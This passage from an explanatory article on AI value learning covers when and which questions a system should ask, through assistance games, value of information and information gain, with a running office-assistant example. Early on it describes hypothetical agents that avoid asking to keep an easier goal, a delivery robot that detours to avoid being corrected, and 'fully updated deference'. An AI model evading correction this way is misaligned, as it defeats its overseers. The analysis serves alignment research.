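In the repaired version, the agent scores each outcome by the goal that is correct in the world where the outcome occurs. If the programmer says "cake", the agent makes a cake, which is worth 1. If the programmer says "death", it causes three deaths, which are worth 3. Asking is now worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

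A subtler failure remains when the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". In this design, the probabilities of the goals change only when the agent hears the answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its goals stay half-and-half and three deaths are still worth 1.5. It therefore avoids the question to keep a goal that is easier to satisfy.

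| Version | Asking | Not asking | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.5 | Makes three deaths without asking |
| Repaired | 2 | 1.5 | Asks |
| Repaired, but it can predict "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | Makes three deaths without asking |

Armstrong's condition for blocking this is that no action, including not asking, may shift the expected probability of any goal. For every action a and every candidate goal u:

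expected value of P(u is correct | a) = P(u is correct)

An answer can change the agent's probabilities a great deal, but the agent can't expect its own choices to move them in a particular direction. If it can predict the answer "cake", its probability for cake must already be 1. It then assigns no value to three deaths, so it makes a cake whether or not it asks. The office assistant satisfies the condition for Q2, since its expected probability for N is 0.2 with or without the question. The proof of Good's theorem uses the same fact, that the posteriors average to the prior.

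A reader's comment under the post suggests one way to satisfy the condition. A "possible world" can include what the programmer would say if the agent asked, even when it never does. Predicting the answer then tells the agent which world it is in. (A later section returns to "riggable" learning, in which a system can shift the expected result by its own actions.)

Paul Christiano gives a more ordinary example in an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. A delivery robot is 60% sure its user wants a parcel at home and 40% sure the user wants it at the office. The robot always maximises whichever reward function best explains the user's behaviour so far, which is currently the one that rewards delivery to the home. One route there passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the robot predicts that the user might redirect it to the office, it will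 take an inefficient detour to avoid being seen, because its current reward function gives no reward for delivering to the office.

One of Christiano's fixes is to give the robot a fixed goal that it is uncertain about. The goal is whatever the user's reward function turns out to be, given all their past and future interactions. New interactions then change only the robot's beliefs about that goal, so it values information about the user's wishes just as it values information about traffic.

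### The assistance game

The assistance game is a formal model with a fixed but partly unknown goal of this kind. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on a related project, describes the naive plan researchers had at the time, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

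Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function by observation and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want them to have their coffee. It would also learn slowly from someone who makes coffee efficiently and without explanation. It would do better to ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol is for.

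The game has eight parts, listed here with the office assistant as the machine.

| Part | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| W | States of the world | Which files exist, and who has them |
| A_H | The person's actions | Answering, labelling a file, doing nothing |
| A_R | The machine's actions | Sending, withholding, asking Q2 |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | What happens to a file after an action |
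| Θ | Possible reward parameters θ | S, P and N |
| r | Reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1, −10 or 0 for the budget, minus the cost of any interruption |
| P₀ | Probability distribution over the first state and θ | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the meanings |
| γ | Discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later reward counts |

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step both the person and the machine see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. T then gives the probabilities for the next state. A good pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t.

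Since both players receive the person's reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is written into their goals. Asking Q2 is one more action in A_R. It brings no direct reward and interrupts the person, so the machine chooses it only if the answer is likely to improve later rewards enough to outweigh the interruption.

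Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, so at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's beliefs about θ. The office assistant could therefore summarize its whole history with the manager as the probabilities of S, P and N. The proof assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ, which real managers and assistants can't do.

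*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance games with the more common arrangement, in which one process learns a reward function from feedback and another acts on it. A separate learning process has to decide what to ask without knowing which decisions will come up. In an assistance game, one policy both learns and acts, so it can wait to see what it needs to know. In one example, a robot making an apple pie might find worms in the apples. It doesn't know whether bad apples go in the compost or the trash, and it asks only if it finds a worm. In another, the person is busy and the robot doesn't know which pie filling they prefer. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later.

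The office assistant could do the same by preparing the email to the client before it asks Q2. If the client then cancels the request, the assistant no longer needs to ask.

The framework is easier to define than to use. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Scaling them up requires planning under uncertainty, which quickly becomes intractable, and an accurate model of how people behave. The theory is also recent. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated play. In their version the assistant sees only what the person does, while the person also sees a hidden state of the world. (Versions of the assistance game for language models come up in a later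 section.)

### Deciding when to interrupt

Designers can use value of information without solving a whole assistance game. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested an early system that did this while a robot was performing a task. Before deployment, the robot learns how good each action would be under many different reward functions. During the task, it keeps a probability for each reward function and considers questions of the form "would you prefer this action or that one?" For each question, it works out the possible answers, how each would change those probabilities, and how much better its next choice would be as a result. The robot asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold.

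Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slower one and can't move left. An aggressive driver would want it to overtake on the right, while a cautious one would rather it slowed down. The best action depends on a preference the car hasn't learned, so asking the driver is valuable here. On an empty road, the car may have learned just as little about the driver, but the answer wouldn't change what it does next.

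Myers and colleagues asked 22 people to supervise a simulated car through a web page. Each person completed five drives with this method, five with a car that asked when it was most uncertain about the value of its best action, and five with a car that asked at random.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
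| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Same question asked at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The comparison with the uncertainty method is the most useful because it separates being uncertain from needing an answer. The car that asked when it was uncertain asked more questions, repeated most of them, and kept less closely to people's preferred speeds. But the study was small, and only one of the five ratings people gave, the one about important decision points, showed a statistically significant advantage over the uncertainty method.

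The designers also took two shortcuts that matter outside a simulator. They assumed that people answer immediately, which a driver in city traffic may be unable to do, and they didn't measure how much an interruption burdened the person being asked. They set the threshold to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted, so the study is better evidence about when to ask than about how often.

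*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tested timing in a different task, in which a system recommends academic papers and can stop to query teachers about their preferences. One version chose when to query, while others followed fixed schedules, exploring first and recommending later. Across 20 simulated problems, the version that chose when to query earned the highest average reward. Two of the fixed schedules found the best option about as often, but they spent longer exploring and earned less. The experiment supports Shah and colleagues' case for combining learning and acting, although only in a simple problem with simulated teachers.

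Myers and colleagues value a question only by its effect on the current run. The planner in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025) also counts how useful the learning will be on later tasks. Counted this way, Q2 is worth 2.6 to the office assistant over five drafts, instead of 0.52 for one.

### Can refining values also be worth the time?

Good's theorem covers Q2 because what the manager means by "confidential" is a fact, and the assistant has the possible meanings on its list. Sometimes, though, nobody has drawn the relevant distinction yet. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. They see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. On reflection they realise the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can be satisfied.

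London and Mohseni call this value refinement and model it as splitting one option into two finer versions. Their theorem applies to the option that currently looks best and has two main conditions. First, the option's present value must equal the value the agent expects it to have after refinement, so the agent can't predict that reflection will make it look better or worse. Second, there must be some chance that the two versions differ in value. If refining the option takes no time or other resources, it then has strictly positive expected value, because the agent can pick the better version instead of having to accept an average of the two.

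Suppose the office assistant's best option is to withhold the draft budget, which has a value of 0. It could do this by ignoring the client or by telling the client when the final budget will come out. If it would otherwise have been equally likely to do either, and they turn out to be worth −0.3 and 0.3, distinguishing between them raises the value of its best option from 0 to 0.3.

The theorem is correct but less useful to a value learner than it might seem, because it measures the gain by the agent's valuations after refinement, and its two conditions do not ensure that these are more accurate than the old ones. Suppose both ways of withholding the budget are really worth 0, and a careless process of reflection gives each of them 0.3 or −0.3 at random. The average is still 0 and the versions sometimes differ, so both conditions hold. The assistant would expect to gain 0.15 by picking the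 higher score, but the manager would gain nothing.

London and Mohseni restrict their account to more precise versions of commitments the agent already has, which rules out random scores. But an assistant can't tell by reflection alone whether it has made the manager's commitments more precise or replaced them with its own. It can use reflection to think of a distinction, such as between budgets with and without salary figures, and then ask the manager whether it matters.

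They also prove a rule for when to stop. If each refinement has a fixed cost, the agent should continue as long as it expects the next one to gain at least that much. This assumes that the gains keep shrinking towards zero, which isn't always true of questions, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the manager says yes to Q2 and the assistant suspects a slip. Asking once more is worth nothing, because a "no" would only bring the probability of N back to 0.2, and the assistant would still withhold the budget. But if the manager's slips are independent, two further questions are worth 0.18 together, before costs, because two "no" answers would bring the probability down to 0.027 and the assistant would send the budget.

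### What happens when the system is nearly certain?

A system that asks because it is uncertain will stop asking when it thinks it has learned enough. Researchers call one form of this problem "fully updated deference". The table shows how the value of asking Q2 depends on what the assistant already believes.

| Probability that the budget is confidential | Choice without asking | Value of asking Q2 |
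|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send | 0 |
| 5% | Send | 0.36 |
| 20% | Withhold | 0.52 |
| 40% | Withhold | 0.14 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 |

At 50% the assistant stops asking but keeps the file inside the firm, so it does little harm. At 1% it sends the file without asking. As with the phone list earlier, if the assistant treated the manager's objection purely as evidence, the objection would not outweigh a belief that strong.

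If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, this is the right policy on average, since the objection is probably a slip. Hadfield-Menell makes a similar point in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A robot can do better than the person giving it orders only if it sometimes deviates from them. But the thesis also shows that a robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model leaves out something the person cares about.

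The same thing can happen in the office. Suppose the manager means stamped files and anything about a merger, a rule that is not on the assistant's list. The assistant asks Q1 and Q2, and the manager correctly answers no to both. The assistant now gives S a probability of 93%, P 6% and N 0.5%. The next file is an unstamped, unpublished memo about a merger, with no personal data. Only N would make it confidential, so the assistant sees no value in asking and sends it. The manager's correct answers have made the assistant confident in the wrong rule.

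One reply is to keep some probability for a meaning that isn't on the list. Yudkowsky argues that an AI can value learning about the last 10% of its goal even when it has no specific idea what that part contains. Suppose the assistant starts by giving 5% to "something else", under which either answer to any question is equally likely. After the same two answers, it thinks there is a 1.9% chance that the merger memo is confidential, and asking about it is worth 0.07, which is enough to justify a quick question. But after one more "no" about a file like the draft budget, the value falls to zero. Keeping some probability for "something else" only delays the problem, because every answer that fits S also counts against "something else".

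The other fix on Arbital is for the delivery robot to learn what its user wants from the process as well as from the result. If asked whether the robot should take a detour to avoid correction, the user would obviously say no. A robot that had learned this would stay within reach of correction even if it were sure where to deliver the parcel. Christiano considers this approach more ad hoc than the fixed but uncertain goal, though easier to build into systems with limited memory and computing power.

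For the office assistant, such a preference might be "ask me before you send out a kind of file you haven't sent before". With this preference, the assistant would have asked before sending the merger memo. It would also interrupt the manager with some questions that it wouldn't have asked under the value-of-information calculation, and it would have to learn what counts as a new kind of file.

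## How does it choose which question to ask?

The office assistant could ask about any of ten thousand files, but the manager will answer only a few questions, so the assistant needs to score the possible questions before asking one. Value of information can provide this score, but only for a particular decision whose possible outcomes already have numerical values. Researchers who study reward learning more often use expected information gain, which measures, in bits, how much a question will reduce uncertainty about the candidate meanings on average.

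### Uncertainty about the answer, minus noise

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over every possibility)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The assistant's priors for S, P and N (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) have an entropy of 1.485 bits. If the manager says no to Q1, about the phone list, the entropy falls to 0.566 bits. If the manager says yes, it falls only to 1.343 bits, because P and N both remain plausible. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected entropy after the answer is 0.954 bits. The expected information gain of Q1 is 1.485 minus 0.954, or 0.53 bits.

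Bıyık and colleagues use an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

information gain = H(answer) − (average over meanings m of H(answer | m))

H(answer) measures how poorly the assistant can predict what the manager will say, for whatever reason. The term after the minus sign measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the assistant already knew what the manager meant. This remaining unpredictability is noise, and the assistant can't learn anything about the meaning from it. The manager answers wrongly one time in ten, whatever they mean, so the noise is always the entropy of a 90/10 split, or 0.47 bits.

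| Question | Chance of "yes" | Uncertainty about the answer | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: is the phone list confidential? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Q2: is the draft budget confidential? | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Is the stamped contract confidential? | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

All three meanings imply that the stamped contract is confidential, so the assistant is unsure how the manager will answer that question only because the manager might make a mistake. Q1 scores highest because it divides the probability evenly, with S on one side and P and N on the other. If the manager never made mistakes, Q1 would provide one full bit of information, the most any yes-or-no question can provide. A system therefore needs about ten such questions to pick out one meaning from 1,000 equally likely ones, even with a perfect supervisor.

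A learner that leaves out the noise term can get stuck. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) simulates a learner that chooses a starting square on a grid and asks an expert to show how to cross the grid from there. One square is a jail that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert picks one at random. An earlier method chose the starting squares from which the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Learners that used information gain found the best route within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

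### Information or a better decision?

When a client is waiting for the draft budget, Q2 is the better question, even though Q1 brings more information. A "no" to Q1 lowers the probability that the budget is confidential from 0.2 to 0.04, and sending it is then worth 0.56. The assistant hears "no" half the time, so Q1 is worth 0.28 for this decision, compared with 0.52 for Q2.

If the client wants the phone list instead, with the same gain and loss, asking Q1 alone has no value, even though it is about that file. This is because a "no" still leaves a 10% chance that the list is confidential, just above the limit of 1 in 11. An assistant that looks only one question ahead can again miss answers that are useful only in combination. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts the uncertainty Q1 removes, even if the answer alone wouldn't change the decision.

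*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) derives information gain as the special case of value of information in which the decision is to identify the right hypothesis. Suppose the assistant's only job were to state a probability for each meaning, and its reward were the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the true one. Hearing the answer to Q1 first would then be worth 0.53, the same as its information gain in bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed information gain as a measure in 1956, had in mind experiments whose goal is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes this remark and recommends decision theory where some outcomes are better than others, as in clinical trials.

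Bajgar and colleagues compared the two aims in a grid of 100 squares with random rewards. The learner would only ever start from two of the squares, so much of the grid was irrelevant. One version of the learner sought information about its own costly mistakes and gave more weight to squares it expected to visit often. By its fiftieth question, it was earning as much reward as the best route would. A version that sought information about the rewards themselves did worse. The two aims led to about the same performance in a smaller grid where every square was an equally likely start. Without the weighting by visits, seeking information about mistakes did no better than seeking information about rewards.

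So a system should choose questions by decision value when it knows which decisions are coming, and by information when they could be almost anything. In its first week, the office assistant doesn't know what clients will request, so it has good reason to ask Q1. Once a client is waiting for the budget, it should ask Q2.

### How the search works

A robot's reward function usually has several weights, such as one for speed and one for distance from obstacles, so there are infinitely many candidates. Bıyık and colleagues approximate the calculation as follows:

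1. Draw a sample of candidate reward functions, such as 100, from the robot's current beliefs. More probable candidates turn up more often.
2. Make a list of possible questions. In their simulations, this was 500,000 pairs of movements generated with random controls, each pair forming the question "which do you prefer?"
3. Use the answer model to work out how likely each answer is under each sampled reward function, and score every question.
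4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, draw a new sample and return to step 3.

For M sampled reward functions w, the score of a question is:

(1/M) × sum over every answer a and sample w of P(a | w) × log₂(P(a | w) / average of P(a | w′) over all samples w′)

For Q1, the average probability of each answer is 0.5. A sample in which S is true gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" a probability of 0.1, so it contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53. Samples of P and N also contribute 0.53, so the average is the 0.53 bits calculated above. The formula is fast to compute because the robot doesn't have to calculate a posterior for each possible answer. It also works for other kinds of question, including the questions about reward functions in active inverse reward design, which a later section describes.

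Step 4 is greedy, meaning that the robot picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. With 500,000 possible questions and two answers to each, looking two questions ahead would require computing 500 billion scores. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) describes the process as a sequential decision problem in which each question is an action that changes what the learner knows. Greedy selection is one possible policy for this problem, and a planner could in principle do better.

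It is unclear how much information a robot loses by choosing questions greedily instead of following the best sequence. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that a greedy robot asking three times as many questions gets at least 95% of the information in the best sequence. But the proof relies on a theorem about choosing a fixed set, whereas the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, report in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that the method has no known theoretical guarantee. The better argument for greedy selection is that it has worked well in experiments.

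Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's score and stops when the best question scores below zero. The penalty has to be in bits, but it isn't obvious how many bits a minute of the manager's time is worth. In their simulations, they tuned the penalty on simulated users. Value of information is easier to use here because it measures the benefit of the answer and the burden of the interruption on the same scale.

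Asking one question at a time can be slow, since the robot has to repeat the sampling and the search while the person waits. It also prevents several people from answering at once. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) therefore choose questions in batches. The robot can't just take the ten highest-scoring questions, because they are often nearly the same. For the office assistant, a question about the phone list and one about a spreadsheet of staff birthdays each score 0.53 bits, but together they provide only 0.74 bits, since they test the same distinction. The questions about the phone list and the draft budget together provide 0.83 bits, although the budget question scores lower by itself.

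The batch study draws questions at random using a determinantal point process, which makes similar questions unlikely to appear together. In a common version, the chance of drawing two questions with scores s and t is proportional to s²t²(1 − c²), where c is their similarity from 0 to 1, so two identical questions (c = 1) never appear together. Larger batches save more computing time, but the robot chooses every question in a batch before it has the answers to the others, so people may have to answer more questions in total.

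### Questions that people cannot answer

Before information gain became standard, many robotics researchers used a criterion called volume removal. The robot picks the question whose answer should, on average, remove the most probability from its set of hypotheses. The score can be written as:

1 − (sum of P(a)² over every answer a)

This score has no noise term, so a question gets the top score whenever its answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. Q1 scores 0.5, the maximum for two answers, and Q2 scores 0.38. But "should I email the client at 10:00 or 10:01?" also scores 0.5 if the manager doesn't care and would pick at random. The email question's information gain is zero, because all the uncertainty about the answer is noise.

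Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot can get the highest volume-removal score by asking someone to compare two identical movements. They also describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which starts out considering every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question divides the possible speeds in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. Bıyık and colleagues think the criterion had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before reaching the useless ones.

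Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions by information gain, which is high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. In four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, robots learned faster this way, and the users made fewer mistakes. They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

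People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of those tasks, participants preferred the movement the robot had learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The groups were small, but the agreement between the proof, the simulations and the ratings makes a strong case against volume removal.

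However, a question that the answer model predicts will be easy may still be hard for the person. A manager might struggle with one full of legal terms, for example. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person.

### Differences that do not change behaviour

Information gain also counts distinctions that will never affect a decision. For example, two versions of P might differ only on fax cover sheets, in a firm that no longer sends faxes.

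Ellis and colleagues avoid such questions by having the designer choose a measure of how alike two reward functions are in practice, such as whether they rank movements in the same order. The robot then asks the question that should leave its remaining candidates most alike by that measure. Once all the plausible candidates lead to the same behaviour, more questions don't help, even if the robot is still unsure of the exact weights. With one particular measure, this method is the same as choosing questions by information gain.

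The difference matters most when a system learns in one setting and works in another. In one simulation, a system learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon for a patient by asking about the movements of one model of arm, then had to apply what it learned to a different model. In another, a system learned what people consider good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over, but all the answers were simulated. On the forum task, the version designed to predict people's choices matched their rankings better than the version designed to match rankings, so designing for a particular measure doesn't guarantee the best result on it.

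Ellis and colleagues built on a 2020 method by Nils Wilde and others that is even closer to decision value. It looks for two plausible reward functions where acting on the wrong one would give a much worse result, and shows the person the best movement under each. The robot must therefore be able to find the best movement for any reward function, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

Since then, researchers have extended information gain more than they have replaced it. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe it as the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. They extend it to small neural networks, for which sampling from the robot's beliefs (step 1 above) is much harder. Their system tracks its uncertainty about only 200 combinations of the network's weights. On 12 simulated control tasks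 with 60 questions each, they tested three criteria for choosing questions, each with five ways of tracking uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as choosing questions at random in all five cases. This modest advantage suggests that choosing questions carefully helps little if the system misjudges what it doesn't know. None of the methods did well on answers pooled from many people, and it is unclear whether this approach would work for the much larger reward models used to train chatbots.

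*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents a method that designs both the options in each question and the situation the question is about. With ten simulated users, the method cut the error in the learned reward by 84% on a grid task and 97% on a task with street maps, compared with the best alternative. The resulting behaviour was only five percentage points more accurate on the grid task and one point more accurate on the map task, where it was already about 90% accurate before the first question and had little room to improve. These figures support Ellis and colleagues' argument that a reward function can become far more accurate while the behaviour it produces barely changes.

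### Wind, elevation and brains

All these methods start from a list of things that might matter. Soares considers a system that has to find them itself. In its training data, happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly. The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, so the system might build machines that mimic happy people. The programmers may not have thought to include such machines in the data and rate them poorly, so to be safe, the system would have to notice that they are missing and ask about them.

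The data leaves countless other gaps. Soares imagines the system asking about wind patterns for a week and elevation for another, so that the programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether brains are necessary. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't prevent this. If the system thinks there is a 50% chance that wind matters and a 50% chance that brains do, and one answer in ten is wrong, each question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If it gives wind only a 1% chance, the expected gain from asking about wind falls to 0.025 bits. How well this method works therefore depends heavily on whether the system starts with sensible priors.

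Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, and points to work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues. A child who sees three horses and hears the word "horse" applies it to all horses but not to all animals, because three random animals would be unlikely to all be horses. The child also doesn't take the word to mean "all horses except Clydesdales", which fits the examples but is an unnatural category with a low prior. A system with similar priors would give little probability to "happy people below 500 metres", so it wouldn't spend a week asking about elevation. "Human-shaped things that look happy" is a more natural category, so the system would still rank the question about brains near the top of its list.

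Language models have since made this kind of common sense much easier to obtain. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup from demonstrations. A language model first removes the features that most people wouldn't consider necessary for the task. If a remaining feature, such as the distance to a laptop, varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have forgotten about it. The robot can't tell which, so it asks. In the simulations, four features mattered and four others (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) didn't. In every condition, the robot learned at least as well as one that asked about random features.

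If the language model wrongly removes a feature, the robot can never ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) avoids this by using a prior that puts the weights of apparently irrelevant features near zero but still lets answers move them. The robot keeps what it has learned about features that the demonstrations taught well, and resets the badly taught ones to a flat prior. It then selects questions by ordinary information gain, which leads it to ask about the badly taught features because most of its uncertainty is about them.

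In simulation, this prior improved on the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and by 30.8% in the best case. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so a large part of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the relevant ones. But the method depends on sorting the features correctly, because a robot that mistakes a well-taught feature for a badly taught one discards good evidence.

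Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and these explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. Some participants were less happy about focusing on one feature, and one preferred to balance them all. In simulations with one badly taught feature, robots that gave explanations learned quickly at first but then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

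Another remedy is to weight questions by their stakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a file is confidential, and sending it would gain 1 if it isn't but lose 200 if it is. Asking whether it is confidential yields only 0.025 bits, the same as the question about wind, but is worth 0.69 because a "no" would make the file safe enough to send. Ranking questions by value of information would therefore put the question about brains ahead of the one about wind if the system knew how terrible a world of happy-looking machines would be.

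But the stakes are part of what the system is trying to learn. It has to estimate them from its candidate reward functions, and a far-fetched candidate under which wind matters a million times more than anything else could dominate its questions. The system therefore still needs sensible priors. A language model can probably supply them for ordinary tasks, so it now seems unlikely that a system would spend a week asking about wind. Cases that people haven't thought about are harder, because a language model that learned from their writing may share their blind spots.

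### Meanings that are not on the list

A system can't score a hypothesis it doesn't represent, whatever priors or stakes it uses. Suppose again that the manager means stamped files and anything about a merger. Each of S, P and N classifies an unstamped merger memo without personal data the same way as the draft budget, so for the assistant, asking about the memo is equivalent to asking Q2. It has no reason to choose the memo over any of the thousands of other files it considers equivalent.

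Even if the manager brings up the memos, the assistant may learn the wrong lesson. If the manager answers correctly, saying no to Q1 and Q2 and then that three merger memos are confidential, N's probability rises from 0.5% to 77% because N fits the last three answers best. The assistant now thinks that every unpublished file is probably confidential, including the draft budget, which the manager has said is not. The assistant would have given the three answers about the memos a combined probability of only 0.4%. A designer could have it treat such unlikely answers as a sign that its list is incomplete, but it can do so only after hearing them.

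People who write the list can also miss things. Soares cites an experiment in which researchers used an algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines, a possibility the researchers hadn't considered. Both of Merker and colleagues' methods likewise start with a list of features from a person or a language model.

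The assistant could ask an open question, such as "What else makes a file confidential?" If the manager mentioned mergers, the assistant could add that meaning to its list. But information gain over S, P and N can't measure how useful the question is, because the benefit comes from finding meanings that aren't on the list. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that value of information similarly doesn't directly cover information worth having before anyone has specified a decision. A designer who wants the assistant to ask open questions may have to schedule them, perhaps once a month, regardless of the scores.

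## What do questions add to labelled examples?

The office assistant also gets labels without asking, whenever the manager marks a file during ordinary work. Suppose the next fifty labels are all for stamped, unpublished contracts and for press releases like the earlier one. S, P and N fit these labels equally well, so their probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Suppose that one file in a hundred separates the meanings and the manager labels files at random. The manager must label 100 files on average to reach the first useful one, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 is useful. If half of the useful files resemble the phone list and half resemble the draft budget, the manager must label 300 files on average before the assistant has seen both kinds.

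But the assistant can find these files without any labels by working out how S, P and N would each classify every file it can read. It can then ask Q1 and Q2, so two questions replace about 300 labels. Questions save this many labels only because the useful files are rare. If every second file distinguished between the meanings, the assistant would need two labels on average to get a useful one, and it would have little reason to interrupt anyone with questions.

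### Finding a threshold

Suppose "confidential" covers contracts above a certain value, and the assistant has to find the cut-off to within 1/1000 on a scale that ranks the firm's contracts from 0 to 1. If it can choose which contracts to ask about, it first asks whether the one in the middle is confidential. A "yes" puts the cut-off in the lower half and a "no" puts it in the upper half, so the assistant next asks about the middle of that half. Ten answers reduce the range to 1/1024.

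A random label helps only if its contract falls in the gap between the highest contract known to be below the cut-off and the lowest one known to be above it. After n random labels the gap is roughly 1/n wide, so the assistant needs on the order of a thousand labels. In general, for a permitted error of ε, a passive learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε) (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). For a permitted error of one in a million, that is about a million labels for the passive learner and about twenty for binary search.

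This is close to the best case for asking. Suppose instead that contracts are confidential only if their value falls in a narrow band covering a thousandth of the scale. The binary search can't start until the assistant has found a contract inside the band, which takes on the order of a thousand labels whether or not the assistant chooses which contracts are labelled. An assistant that assumed no contract was confidential would already be right about 999 contracts in 1,000, so most of these labels would check its rule without improving it. Checking is still worthwhile if sending a confidential contract would do serious harm.

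### Noise and complicated rules

The threshold example also assumes that the manager never makes a mistake. If one answer in ten is wrong, wherever the contract lies on the scale, each question provides at most 0.53 bits, and the assistant needs at least 19 questions instead of ten. If four answers in ten are wrong, it needs at least 340. The problem is worse if the manager makes more mistakes near the cut-off, as people tend to do with borderline cases. An active learner asks about exactly those cases, so it gets the answers that are closest to random.

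Zhu describes a classical result that active learning offers no improvement over passive learning when noise is high. Hanneke (2025) has since proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, that active learning always has some advantage. For any class of rules, the leading term in the number of labels needed (the part that dominates at high precision) is smaller for the best active learner, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule in the class. The saving can be large if the best rule misclassifies 5% of files, but may be slight if it misclassifies 40%.

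The two results are compatible because the older one is about how fast the number of labels grows as the permitted error shrinks. Without noise, letting the learner choose which examples to have labelled can reduce the number of labels needed from a thousand to ten. With a fixed amount of noise, halving the permitted excess error roughly quadruples the number of labels whether or not the learner chooses, so choosing only reduces the total by a roughly constant factor. Zhu recovers the larger reduction by letting the learner abstain on uncertain cases, with a slightly smaller penalty than for guessing. The office assistant could do this by leaving borderline contracts to the manager instead of trying to learn exactly where the cut-off lies.

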